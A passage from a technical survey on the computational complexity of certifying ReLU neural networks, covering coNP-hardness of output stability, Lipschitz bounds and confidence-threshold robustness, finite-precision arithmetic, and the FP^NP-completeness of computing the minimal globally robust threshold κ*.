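| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On strings of zeros and ones, M counts the true clauses. Fractional inputs cannot give a larger value, because M never exceeds the number of clauses that are true after rounding every coordinate above ½ to 1 and every other coordinate to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its entries were already 0 before rounding, so it added nothing to M. Every other clause adds at most 1.

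Therefore, M reaches m if the formula has a solution and never exceeds m − 1 if it has none. In both cases, M is never negative and is 0 at the centre of the cube, (½, …, ½).

### Output stability

Let the inputs of M range over the cube from 0 to 1 in each coordinate, and set ε = 1 and δ = m − ½. Any two inputs in the cube are then within ε of each other. If the formula has a solution, M equals m there and 0 at the centre of the cube, and these values differ by more than δ. If the formula has no solution, all values of M lie between 0 and m − 1, so no two differ by more than δ. M is therefore output-stable exactly when the formula has no solution, which makes output stability coNP-hard. Wurm first proved this in 2024, with a deeper version of M and an infinite ε.

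Local robustness at the centre, with radius ½ and the same δ, also covers the whole cube, because no point of the cube is more than ½ from the centre. Its answer is again "yes" exactly when the formula has no solution, so the local and global questions always have the same answer on these instances. M takes its lowest possible value at the centre, so one member of the worst pair is known in advance and the only difficulty is finding the other. The reduction shows that global stability is at least as hard as local robustness in the worst case, but it gives no evidence that searching for two inputs is harder than searching for one.

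The numbers in this reduction look artificial, because a tolerance of m − ½ grows with the formula and ε = 1 covers the entire domain. One more unit removes the first problem. Wurm defines

g(z) = max(0, M(z) − (m − 1))

which is 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution. If it has one, g is 1 at the solution and still 0 at the centre. The tolerance can now be ½ for every formula, with ε = ½. Estimating the largest output change is no easier than computing it, because that change is either 0 or 1, and any estimate guaranteed to be within some constant factor of the truth would tell these cases apart.

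We can fix the second problem by shrinking the cube. Feeding g the input ½ + (x − ½)/(2ε) in each coordinate fits the whole construction into a box of radius ε around the centre. The bounds on M hold for all real inputs, so they still hold outside the box. Output stability is therefore coNP-hard for any fixed ε up to ½. However, the rescaling makes the network steeper. For ε = 0.01, it multiplies the first layer's weights by 50.

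Local robustness is hard in small neighbourhoods even without steep weights, as Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed. They start from a graph whose edges carry positive or negative whole numbers as weights. The question is whether we can split the nodes into two groups so that the weights of the edges between the groups add up to more than 0. This problem is NP-complete. Their network has one input per node and computes

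φ(x) = sum over all edges {i, j} of wᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − xⱼ|

with two ReLU units per edge, since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). Suppose there are three nodes, with weights 2 between nodes 1 and 2, −1 between nodes 1 and 3, and −3 between nodes 2 and 3. Separating node 1 from the others cuts edges with total weight 1, and φ(1, 0, 0) is also 1.

Every split corresponds to an input of zeros and ones at which φ equals the weight of the split. Conversely, any input with φ(x) > 0 yields a split with positive weight. If the nodes are placed on a line at the positions xᵢ, each cutting point on the line splits them into two groups, and φ(x) is the weight of the split added up over all cutting points. If this total is positive, at least one of the splits has positive weight.

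Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies φ(x) by the same number, so if φ is positive anywhere, it is positive arbitrarily close to 0. A classifier whose first score is always 0 and whose second score is φ(x − x₀) assigns x₀ to the first class, since ties go to the smallest index. For any radius, this classifier is locally robust at x₀ exactly when no split has positive weight. Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved more generally that, for a network with one hidden layer and one output, checking an upper limit on the output is coNP-hard over any set of inputs that contains a small ball, so shrinking the neighbourhood does not make a local query easy in the worst case. Earlier hardness proofs needed many outputs or many layers.

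### Confidence thresholds

M also settles confidence-threshold robustness. The arguments here are short derivations from Wurm's network and not published theorems.

Consider a two-class classifier whose first score is always m − ½ and whose second score is M(z), with confidence defined as the margin between them. Let κ = m − ½ and ε = ½. At the centre M is 0, so the classifier chooses the first class with confidence exactly κ. If the formula has a solution, the second class wins at that solution with a score of m, and because the solution lies at distance ½ from the centre, this violates the asymmetric condition. If the formula has no solution, M never exceeds m − 1, so the first class wins everywhere and no violation exists. The classifier is therefore robust exactly when the formula has no solution.

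The classifier above needs a small change for the symmetric condition, which only counts pairs in which the network is confident about both inputs. In that classifier, the second class never wins by more than ½. We can instead use the scores ½ and g(z). The margin is then ½ both at the centre, where the first class wins, and at any solution, where the second class wins. With κ = ½ and ε = ½, the centre and a solution form a pair that violates both the symmetric and asymmetric conditions. If there is no solution, g is 0 everywhere and the first class always wins.

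The same classifier works for softmax confidence. Multiplying both scores by 10 raises the margin at these two points from ½ to 5, which gives a softmax confidence of 99.3%. The question is therefore coNP-hard even if the operator only acts on answers with at least 99% confidence. The upper bound from the doubled network did not cover softmax, so we have coNP-hardness for softmax confidence but not coNP-completeness.

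### Plain classification robustness

For any positive ε, a network satisfies plain classification robustness on a connected domain only if it gives every input the same class. On the unit cube with ε = 0.1, for example, we can go from any input to any other in a straight line, in at most ten steps of length 0.1 or less. The class cannot change in any single step, so the two inputs have the same class. A smaller ε requires more steps, but the argument is the same.

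This argument also applies to digital images, although their pixels take only 256 values. As long as ε is at least one brightness level, we can turn any image into any other by changing each pixel one level at a time. The argument does not apply to a domain made of separate regions more than ε apart, because no chain of steps of at most ε leads from one region to another.

The chain argument also lets us run the network once on any input and ask whether all other inputs get the same class, instead of comparing two unknown inputs. This requires only one copy of the network. The question is still coNP-complete, since the classifier with scores ½ and g(z) always chooses the first class exactly when the formula has no solution. Wurm uses g in much the same way to prove that non-interference is coNP-hard. If the entire input is secret, non-interference means that the network's output is constant,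 and g is constant exactly when the formula has no solution.

With a confidence threshold, a classifier can use several classes and still be robust, provided its high-confidence regions for different classes are far enough apart. A path between two such regions can pass through inputs where the network's confidence is below the threshold, and the class may change there without counting as a violation.

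Ties offer another way out, which Wurm describes in his 2024 paper. Suppose that inputs with tied scores may count as either class. His example has one input x and two scores. The first score is

- 0 for x ≤ −1
- x + 1 for −1 ≤ x ≤ −½
- ½ for −½ ≤ x ≤ ½
- x for ½ ≤ x ≤ 1
- 1 for x ≥ 1

and the second score is 1 minus the first. (The paper prints x − 1 for the piece between ½ and 1, which would make the function jump.) The second class wins to the left of −½, the first class wins to the right of ½, and in between the scores are tied. Any two inputs at most 1 apart therefore have a possible class in common, yet the network uses both classes. Wurm calls such functions very artificial, because ordinary training does not produce wide regions of exact ties. They also depend on the convention: if ties go to the smallest index, the class changes abruptly at −½ and the exception disappears.

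### Lipschitz bounds

Wurm (2024) also tries to prove that Lipschitz bounds are coNP-hard, using the clause-counting network. If the formula has a solution, the network's output rises from 0 at the centre to m at distance ½, an average slope of 2m. If it has none, the output reaches at most m − 1, an average slope of 2m − 2. Wurm therefore asks whether the Lipschitz constant is at most 2m − 1. The argument requires the output to grow at a constant rate between the centre and the edge of the cube, and he states that it does.

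This step fails when a clause has several true entries. Take the formula made of all eight clauses on three variables, which has no solution. Here m is 8 and the proposed bound is 15. Move from the centre towards the corner (1, 1, 1), so that a, b and c all have the value t while their negations stay at 0. A clause with k entries among a, b and c then has the value min(1, kt), because the cap applies once the sum reaches 1. Three clauses have one such entry, three have two and one has three. As long as t is at most ⅓, the output is

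3t + 3·2t + 3t = 12t

At t = ⅓, it has reached 4 at a distance of only ⅙ from the centre. The average slope from the centre to that point is 24, which is above 15, although the average slope to the corner is 14. The reduction would therefore wrongly classify this formula as having a solution.

The result itself is correct, and g gives a simple proof. If the formula has no solution, g is constant and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If it has one, g rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of ½, so the constant is at least 2. Checking whether the constant is at most 1 therefore decides 3-SAT. The same proof works for the local version, which compares every input with the centre. It also works for the L₁ distance if we replace the bound 1 with 1/n, because the solution is then n/2 from the centre and the slope is at least 2/n. This answers Wurm's 2024 open question of whether the local version is coNP-complete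 for the L₁ distance.

The network g has three hidden layers, but one is enough for hardness. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and the Euclidean distance, by reduction from minimizing a concave quadratic function over a cube. Froese and colleagues extended the result to every L_p distance, including L₁ and L∞.

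Their reduction starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours and asks whether we can choose one node of each colour so that all the chosen nodes are joined to one another. Each node gets a whole number as its label, chosen so that different edges have different label sums. The network has k inputs, one for each colour, and two kinds of gadget:

- A node gadget for each colour produces a spike of height 1 whenever the input for that colour equals the label of one of its nodes.
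- An edge gadget for each pair of colours produces a spike of height 1 whenever the sum of the two inputs equals the label sum of an edge between those colours.

There are T = k + k(k − 1)/2 gadgets, and they can all peak at once only if the required set of nodes exists. To turn height into slope, Froese and colleagues add an input y and shift every other input by T·y. Each gadget then adds 8T to the slope in the y direction on the rising side of its spike. If the set of nodes exists, all T gadgets can rise together, and the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T². Otherwise, each linear piece has at least one flat gadget, and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. With three colours, T is 6, so the constant is at least 288 if the set exists and at most 280 if it doesn't.

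Without the extra input, this network also shows that output stability is hard with one hidden layer. Its output reaches T if the set of nodes exists and never exceeds T − 1 otherwise. When every gadget is at its peak, raising each input by 0.3 switches off all the spikes. Stability with ε = 0.3 and δ = T − ½ therefore holds exactly when the set does not exist.

A gap between 280 and 288 still leaves room for good estimates, but a second hidden layer rules them out if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis holds that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time subexponential in the number of variables. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves that, under this hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm for the L₁ or L∞ distance can guarantee an estimate within a factor of N^(1−c), where N is the length of the network's description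 and c is any positive constant. The proof uses the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edges between them, which is known to be very hard to approximate.

Froese and colleagues conclude that even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor, however large, is NP-hard for ReLU networks with two hidden layers. Their argument uses the network max(0, φ(x)), where φ is the graph-splitting network. If no split has positive weight, this network is 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0; otherwise the constant is positive. An estimate within any factor would therefore reveal whether a split with positive weight exists.

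Upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant are still easy to compute, and Virmaux and Scaman consider them the more valuable kind of estimate because they limit how quickly the output can change. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an upper bound within a fixed factor of the true value for every network.

*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that computing the Lipschitz constant remains hard for ReLU networks with a single input. The proof uses a deep network that divides an interval into 2ⁿ pieces, one for each assignment of truth values to n variables. The slope on each piece is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the number of two-literal clauses that the assignment makes true. The steepest slope therefore gives the largest number of clauses that can be true together. Approximating that number within a factor better than 22/21 is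 NP-hard, so approximating the Lipschitz constant that closely is also NP-hard.

Whether convexity makes the Lipschitz constant easy to compute depends on the distance. In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) consider networks that add up ReLU units with no negative output weights. Such a function is convex, so finding its minimum is easy, but deciding whether its Euclidean Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. For the L₁ distance, Froese and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant can be computed in polynomial time. The steepness of a linear piece is then its largest coefficient in absolute value. We can maximize the coefficient of one input by moving far enough in the direction of that input to turn on every unit with a positive weight on it and turn off every unit with a negative one. Doing this in both directions for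 each input takes little computation.

A proof that the Lipschitz constant exceeds L also needs only one activation pattern, that of the steepest linear piece. Checking the proof means confirming that the piece's region is full-dimensional and computing its coefficients.

### Euclidean distance

The hardness proofs also work for Euclidean distance with a larger ε, because the corners of the cube are √n/2 from its centre. However, Wurm observed in 2024 that his proof of membership in coNP fails for Euclidean distance because the constraints are no longer linear. He suggested that such problems move from NP to the presumably much larger class ∃ℝ, which contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

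Wurm's 2026 paper shows that one Euclidean condition does not always have this effect. It considers whether all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs lie within δ of one another, so a violation is a pair of such inputs more than δ apart. Once we fix the network's activation pattern on each input, the possible pairs form a polyhedron. The squared distance between the two inputs is convex, so if it has a finite maximum on a polyhedron with corners, it reaches that maximum at a corner. (Wurm treats unbounded distances and polyhedra without corners separately.) Corners have short descriptions, so the violation has a short proof, even though finding the right corner may be hard.

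The same reasoning covers output stability with L∞ distance between inputs and Euclidean distance between outputs. For fixed patterns, the output difference is linear in the two inputs, so its squared length is again convex.

A violation requires two inputs that are close together, and the corner argument no longer applies when that closeness is measured in Euclidean distance. Another method appears to work, although neither of Wurm's papers contains it. For fixed patterns and a linear condition on the outputs, we can find the closest pair of inputs that breaks the condition by solving a convex quadratic program, which can be done exactly in polynomial time. We then compare the squared distance with ε². Borderline cases, where the strict inequality matters, require additional linear programs. This sketch would put the classification definitions in coNP for Euclidean distance between inputs,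 along with output stability when the distance between outputs is L∞. It does not cover output stability with Euclidean distance for both inputs and outputs, which requires maximizing a convex function over a partly round region, where the maximum need not lie at a corner.

Euclidean distance does not cause this problem for a Lipschitz bound on a network with one output. The proof specifies one linear piece, and the sum of that piece's squared coefficients is a rational number that we can compare with L².

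### Finite-precision arithmetic

All of these results assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) examines whether rounding changes the complexity. It studies reachability, the problem in Sälzer and Lange's earlier proof. Searching for a violation of output stability in the doubled network is a case of reachability.

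They first consider networks whose weights are already stored in a fixed number format, such as 16-bit fixed-point numbers. With linear conditions, reachability remains NP-complete. Membership in NP is simpler to prove than with real numbers. Every input has a fixed number of digits, so one can guess the input itself and run the network on it, without using activation patterns. The gadgets in their hardness proof use only the weights and biases 0, ±½ and ±1, which any reasonable format represents exactly. The format also needs about log₂ m bits to count m clauses. Rounding therefore doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case, and the same argument applied to M makes output stability coNP-complete here too.

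The complexity is harder to establish when the problem supplies a network with exact weights and a separate number format in which to run it. The format's width is then written as a number in the problem's description. Seven digits are enough to specify a million bits, so a single input to the network can be exponentially longer than the whole description. Alsmann and colleagues state that reachability with linear conditions is still NP-complete. Their proof of membership relies on exact linear programs having short solutions, but rounding can change which solutions exist. For example, 3x = 1 has the solution ⅓ in exact arithmetic and none in binary fixed-point arithmetic, however many bits we allow. The proof does not establish that a solution in the rounded format must also be short, so this case needs a more careful argument.

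Reachability becomes harder still with bit-vector conditions, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. If the number format is part of the problem, reachability with these conditions is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point arithmetic. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains the polynomial hierarchy. For general floating-point arithmetic, the problem is PSPACE-hard, but its exact class is unknown.

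Alsmann and colleagues use these results to show that rounding alone does not make verification harder. Many readers had misread a 2021 paper by Henzinger and colleagues, which proved the PSPACE-hardness, as evidence that it does. Even with bit-vector conditions, the problem is NP-complete if the network is already stored in its final format. The robustness definitions considered here need only linear conditions.

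Rounding can still make a guarantee false. Most exact verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, and a network that is robust in exact arithmetic may not be robust on actual hardware. Alsmann and colleagues cite a 2021 demonstration of this by Jia and Rinard.

The table below classifies the definitions for exact arithmetic and the L∞ distance. "Copies" is the number of runs of the network that a proof of a violation has to describe.

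| Definition | Copies | Class | Source of the hardness proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 1 | coNP-complete | Wurm (2024) |
| Output stability | 2 | coNP-complete | Wurm (2024) |
| Lipschitz bound | 1 | coNP-complete | Froese and colleagues |
| Plain classification robustness, connected domain | 1 | coNP-complete | derived from the network g of Wurm (2026) |
| Confidence threshold, asymmetric or symmetric, with margin | 2 | coNP-complete | derived from the networks M and g of Wurm (2026) |
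| Confidence threshold, asymmetric or symmetric, with softmax | 2 | coNP-hard | derived from the network g of Wurm (2026) |

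## The cost of computing the minimal globally robust bound

The confidence-threshold questions so far all take the threshold κ as given. Someone choosing a threshold wants the smallest one that works, which is the minimal globally robust bound κ*. Computing κ* appears to be harder than checking a single threshold, but by less than one would expect from its definition. There is the same gap in difficulty between finding the largest safe radius around a single input and checking one radius.

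### The definition of κ*

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define the bound for one class a at a time. Let conf(x) be the score of class a at x minus the highest score of any other class, so that conf(x) is positive when a wins. For changes of at most ε per coordinate, the problem is to

minimize κ such that, for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: conf(x) ≥ κ ⟹ conf(x′) > 0

A tie at x′ counts as a violation here, because conf(x′) is then 0.

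For example, take a classifier with one input x between 0 and 1, where class a has the score max(0, 2x − 1) and the other class always has the score 0.2. Then

conf(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) − 0.2

and class a wins when x is above 0.6. Let ε = 0.1, and call an input vulnerable if some input within ε of it has a confidence of 0 or less. The vulnerable inputs are those up to 0.7, where the confidence is 0.2. Every threshold above 0.2 therefore works, and no lower one does.

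Written out in full, questions about κ* seem to alternate. "Some threshold no larger than t works" has the form

∃κ ≤ t ∀x, x′: …

which is the "exists–for all" form of the backdoor question. "No threshold below t works" has the form

∀κ < t ∃x, x′: …

which is "for all–exists". Taken at face value, both belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give a similar reason for calling the problem highly challenging: finding the minimum means settling global robustness for a large set of thresholds, when even one is difficult.

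### Turning the minimum into a maximum

The alternation disappears because the thresholds are ordered. A classifier that is robust at κ is also robust at every larger threshold. The thresholds that work therefore all lie above those that fail, and we can look for the boundary from below. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call this the dual problem:

maximize κ such that there exist x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, conf(x) ≥ κ and conf(x′) ≤ 0

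This problem is to find the vulnerable input with the highest confidence, and its only quantifiers are existential. One pair of inputs now replaces an infinite family of counterexamples. In the example, the pair (0.7, 0.6) is a counterexample to every threshold up to 0.2.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen made this change because they use a solver for mixed-integer programs, and such solvers do not accept a "for all" over a continuous range. The dual problem becomes a mixed-integer program for the doubled network, with one on–off variable per ReLU unit. They observe that both forms have the same time complexity, and that the second copy of the network doubles the exponent in the worst-case running time compared with local robustness. They do not assign the problem to a complexity class, but its class follows from the dual form and standard results.

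The same method does not work for backdoors. Patches have no natural order in which every patch after a successful one also succeeds, so testing a single patch cannot replace testing all the others.

### Why the minimum needs a precision term

In the example, the threshold 0.2 fails because the input 0.7 has a confidence of exactly 0.2, and moving it to 0.6 produces a tie. Every threshold above 0.2 works, so there is no smallest threshold that works.

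Over the real numbers, the minimum in the original definition does not exist whenever the domain is closed and bounded and some input of class a is vulnerable. One of the vulnerable inputs then has the highest confidence. That confidence fails as a threshold, but every higher value works, so there is no smallest working threshold.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen deal with this by adding a precision term Δ, the smallest difference between numbers that the computer can represent. They prove that the minimum equals Δ plus the maximum in the dual problem. On a computer that stored confidences to three decimal places, the maximum in the example would be 0.2 and the minimum 0.201. Exact arithmetic has no smallest difference, so it is simpler to let κ* be the infimum, the boundary between the thresholds that fail and those that work. It equals the maximum in the dual problem, which is 0.2 in the example.

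If no allowed change can alter the classification of any input of class a, the dual problem has no positive solution, and κ* is 0 by convention. If ε is large enough to turn any input into any other, and the classifier assigns inputs to more than one class, then every input is vulnerable and κ* is the highest confidence that the network gives to class a on any input.

### Yes-or-no questions about κ*

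The dual form shows which class each simple question about κ* belongs to. In the table, t is a positive rational number.

| Question | Equivalent statement | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Is κ* ≥ t? | Some vulnerable input has confidence at least t | NP |
| Is κ* < t? | The classifier is robust at t | coNP |
| Is κ* ≤ t? | No vulnerable input has confidence above t | coNP |
| Is κ* = t? | Some vulnerable input has confidence t, and none has more | DP |

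The second and third rows differ only at the boundary. In the example, κ* ≤ 0.2 is true, although the classifier is not robust at 0.2. The difference does not affect the complexity class, because an algorithm can handle the strict inequality in the third row by maximizing the confidence and comparing the result with t.

The last row combines a question from NP with one from coNP. *The Polynomial Hierarchy*, a chapter of Christos Papadimitriou's textbook on computational complexity, defines DP as the class of problems whose answer is "yes" exactly when an NP problem and a coNP problem both have the answer "yes". The standard DP-complete problem is to decide, given two formulas, whether the first has a solution and the second has none. The chapter distinguishes DP, which contains all of NP and all of coNP, from the class of problems that belong to both NP and coNP, which are presumably easier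 than NP-complete problems. To prove that κ* = t, we have to show a vulnerable input with confidence t and rule out any with higher confidence, and nobody knows a short proof of the second part.

### Finding κ* by binary search

We can compute κ* by repeatedly asking whether κ* ≥ t, halving the remaining interval each time. In the example, the search starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and goes as follows.

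| t | Is κ* ≥ t? | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | no | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | yes | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | yes | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 0.21875 | no | 0.1875 to 0.21875 |

Halving alone would never reach 0.2 exactly. But if we know that κ* is a fraction with a denominator of at most 5, we can stop here, because 1/5 is the only such fraction in the last interval.

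The denominator of κ* is bounded for every ReLU network. Once we fix an activation pattern for each copy and a rival class b that scores at least as high as a at x′, finding the largest κ is a linear program, with κ at most the score of a at x minus the score of any other class at x. There are finitely many such programs, and κ* is the largest of their optima. Like the counterexamples for the doubled network, these optima occur at corners of polyhedra, so they have polynomial length.

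The denominator of κ* is therefore at most a number D with polynomially many digits. Two different fractions with denominators up to D are at least 1/D² apart, so once the search interval is narrower than that, it contains only one candidate. A computer can find this candidate quickly using continued fractions. Narrowing an interval of length 1 this far takes 20 halvings if D is 1,000 and 601 if D is 2³⁰⁰. The number of questions grows with the number of digits in κ*, which is far smaller than the number of possible values.

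Each question is in NP, so computing κ* is in FP^NP. To get one bound for the entire classifier, we take the largest κ* over all classes, which multiplies the work by at most the number of classes. The same argument applies to the symmetric condition, which requires confidence of at least κ at both inputs.

The argument also covers other kinds of perturbation, provided that linear constraints describe how x′ depends on x. For example, it covers a change in an image's brightness, which adds the same unknown number to every pixel. It does not cover multiplying every pixel by an unknown factor, because that produces quadratic constraints.

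FP^NP lies below the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Its yes-or-no counterpart, P^NP or Δ₂ᵖ, consists of the problems decidable in polynomial time with calls to an NP solver, and is contained in both Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ. Polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier are enough to compute κ*. According to Wurm, if that many calls could also always settle whether a backdoor trigger exists, with pixel values from a finite list, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to Δ₂ᵖ.

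### An optimization problem inside κ*

Binary search gives an upper bound on the difficulty of computing κ*. Adding one input to the clause-counting network M from the previous section gives a matching lower bound. The arguments here are derived from Wurm's network and standard theorems, and are not published results about κ*.

Recall that the highest value of M is the largest number of clauses that can be true together, out of m. Add an input s between 0 and 1, and build a two-class network in which the confidence in class a is

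conf(z, s) = 1 + M(z) − (m + 1) · min(1, s/ε)

When the extra input s is 0, the confidence is 1 + M(z), which is at least 1. When s is ε, the confidence is M(z) − m, which is never positive. Every input with s = 0 is therefore vulnerable, because class a no longer wins once s is raised by ε. The confidence is also highest when s is 0, so κ* is 1 plus the largest number of clauses that can be true together. For the formula made of all eight clauses on three variables, every assignment makes seven clauses true, so κ* is 8.

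The construction works for every ε up to 1, although a small ε makes the network steep in s. The second copy of the network adds almost no difficulty, because every input with s = 0 is vulnerable for the same simple reason and the hard part, maximizing M, involves only one copy.

We can replace M with other networks, as long as we replace m with an upper limit on the new network's values. Let g₁ and g₂ be Wurm's networks g for two formulas with separate variables. Each has a highest value of 1 if its formula has a solution and is 0 everywhere otherwise. If we use 2g₁ + g₂ and the limit 3, then κ* is

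- 4 if both formulas have solutions
- 3 if only the first does
- 2 if only the second does
- 1 if neither does.

Asking whether κ* = 3 is therefore the standard DP-complete problem, which makes "Is κ* = t?" DP-complete.

A third choice is to replace M with B·g, for a single formula and a large number B. Then κ* is 1 + B if the formula has a solution and 1 if it has none. An algorithm that estimated κ* to within any fixed factor could tell these cases apart, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee such an estimate for every network. A tool that reports a lower and an upper bound on κ*, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's does, may have to leave a wide gap between them on some networks if it stops early.

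### Why κ* is as hard as anything in FP^NP

To get a problem as hard as any in FP^NP, we give each clause a whole-number weight and ask for the largest total weight of clauses that can be true together. The textbook chapter calls this problem MAX-WEIGHT SAT and proves that it is FP^NP-complete. The underlying theory comes from a 1988 paper by Mark Krentel. Jenner and Torán survey his results in *The Complexity of Obtaining Solutions for Problems in NP and NL*.

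The proof has to encode a series of solver calls in a single maximum. Suppose an algorithm uses a solver to check whether certain formulas have solutions, and each formula may depend on the earlier answers. A record of such a run lists 1 for every "yes" and 0 for every "no", and it must include a solution for every 1, so only the 0s can be wrong.

If we read the list of answers as a binary number, the correct record gives the largest number. When a record contains a wrong 0, we can change the earliest wrong 0 to 1, supply the missing solution and continue the run from there. This gives a larger number whatever the later answers are. For example, if the first formula has a solution and the second then has none, the correct record is 10, which is binary for 2. A wrong 0 at the start may lead to a different second formula that has a solution, but the resulting record is 01, which is binary for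 1.

Clause weights turn this into MAX-WEIGHT SAT. Clauses with very large weights force the truth values to describe a legal record, and single-variable clauses with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on add weight for each of the record's binary digits that is 1. The record ends with the algorithm's output, so the optimal weight alone is enough to recover that output.

The network needs only small changes. We multiply each clause's value in M by its weight and replace m with the total weight W, so that

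conf(z, s) = 1 + M(z) − (W + 1) · min(1, s/ε)

The rounding argument still works for any weights, and the clause units also work for clauses with more or fewer than three entries. Now κ* is 1 plus the optimal weight, so subtracting 1 from κ* solves MAX-WEIGHT SAT. This is a metric reduction in Krentel's sense, since we solve the new problem only once and convert both the problem and the answer in polynomial time. Computing κ* is therefore FP^NP-complete.

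Even a weight as large as 2³⁰⁰ takes only 301 bits to write down, so the network's description stays short. But because the weights are so large, the proof depends on κ* having many significant digits.

According to Jenner and Torán, FP^NP-completeness is normal for the optimization versions of NP-complete problems, including the knapsack problem and integer programming with variables restricted to 0 and 1. The textbook chapter proves it for finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, and notes that the yes-or-no version of this problem has a polynomial-time algorithm if and only if the optimization version does. The same is true of κ*, because computing it by binary search would be fast if checking a threshold were always fast.

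### How many solver calls κ* needs

We can measure the extra work of computing κ* in calls to an NP solver. Checking whether a classifier is robust at one threshold takes one call. In the construction without weights, κ* is a whole number from 1 to m + 1, so binary search needs about log₂ m calls. *Algorithmic properties of the MaxSAT problem in MV-algebras* (2026) recounts Krentel's result that finding the largest number of clauses that can be true together is complete for the problems solvable in polynomial time with O(log m) such calls, so it is as hard as any of them.

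With weights, logarithmically many calls are no longer enough unless P = NP, by an argument that Jenner and Torán also attribute to Krentel. If logarithmically many calls always sufficed to compute κ*, then by FP^NP-completeness they would also suffice to find a solution of any 3-SAT formula that has one. An algorithm that makes c · log₂ n calls can receive at most nᶜ different sequences of answers. We could therefore run it on every possible sequence, without a solver, and check each proposed solution, which would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

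This concerns exact values, but a user who knows that κ* is between 0 and 100 needs only 14 checks to find it to within 0.01. In practice, therefore, the large set of thresholds that worried Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accounts for little of the running time. Most of it goes to the individual checks, each of which is coNP-complete.

Some yes-or-no questions about κ* are presumably harder than all those in the earlier table. *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017) proves that it is Δ₂ᵖ-complete to determine the last binary digit of the largest number a guess-and-check computation can produce. In the weighted construction, this becomes the question of whether κ* − 1 is odd. The answer has no practical use for a classifier, but the result shows that κ* can contain information that one or two solver calls would not be enough to determine.

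### The largest safe radius at a single input

Computing κ* is an optimization problem, so it should be compared with a local optimization problem. Its cost does not by itself show that global robustness is a step harder than local robustness. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen likewise compare the step from a given threshold to κ* with the step from checking one neighbourhood of an input to finding the largest safe one.

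Let r* be the distance from a given input x₀ to the nearest input at which x₀'s class no longer wins. If a radius is safe, every smaller radius is too, so binary search works here as well. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) describes this method, which searches for a violation within some radius and then halves the remaining range. For a fixed activation pattern, the nearest violation under the L∞ distance is again the solution of a linear program. So r* is a fraction of polynomial length, and computing it is in FP^NP.

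It is also FP^NP-complete, as another small derivation from M shows. Let M have clause weights with total W, add an input s, and let the confidence in the class of x₀ be

conf(z, s) = 2W(1 − s) − M(z)

Take x₀ to be the point where every coordinate of z is ½ and s is 0. Its confidence is 2W. To bring the confidence down to 0, s has to rise to at least 1 − M(z)/(2W), which is never below ½ because M(z) is at most W. By the time s has moved that far, z can reach any corner of the cube without increasing the L∞ distance. The nearest violation therefore uses the best assignment, and

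r* = 1 − (optimal weight)/(2W)

For the eight-clause formula with all weights equal to 1, r* is 1 − 7/16 = 9/16. If some assignment made all eight clauses true, r* would be ½. Since the optimal weight can be calculated from r*, computing r* is as hard as MAX-WEIGHT SAT.

Computing the best value therefore raises the complexity from coNP to FP^NP, both for one input and for all inputs. The same increase occurs for output stability. With ε = 1 on the unit cube, the smallest δ for which the weighted M is output-stable is the optimal weight, because M is 0 at the centre and never negative. The global search has twice as many on–off variables as the local one, but this does not change the complexity class.

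Researchers also asked early on whether r* is at least easy to estimate. Weng and colleagues studied algorithms that certify a safe radius r, which may be smaller than r*. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for the L₁ distance can guarantee that r* is at most about ln n times r, where n is the number of units. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.2. Their proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of sets that together contain every item on a list.

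A network from the previous section gives a much stronger result. Froese, Grillo and Skutella's graph-splitting network φ is positive somewhere exactly when some way of splitting the graph has positive weight. Consider a classifier with the scores

1 and φ(x) + s/R

where R is a large number and s is an extra input that is never negative. The starting point has x = 0 and s = 0, so the first class wins there. If a split has positive weight, its weight is a whole number, so φ reaches 1 within L∞ distance 1, and r* is at most 1. If there is no such split, φ is never positive. The second score can then reach 1 only by raising s to R, so r* is R.

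We can make R as large as we like, so an algorithm guaranteed to approximate r* within any fixed factor would solve an NP-complete problem. The same argument works for the L₁ distance if we multiply R by the number of nodes. Weng and colleagues' fast methods are consistent with this, because they certify a radius without guaranteeing how close it is to r*. On small networks, the certified radii were two to three times smaller than the exact ones.

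### Approximating the range of a network

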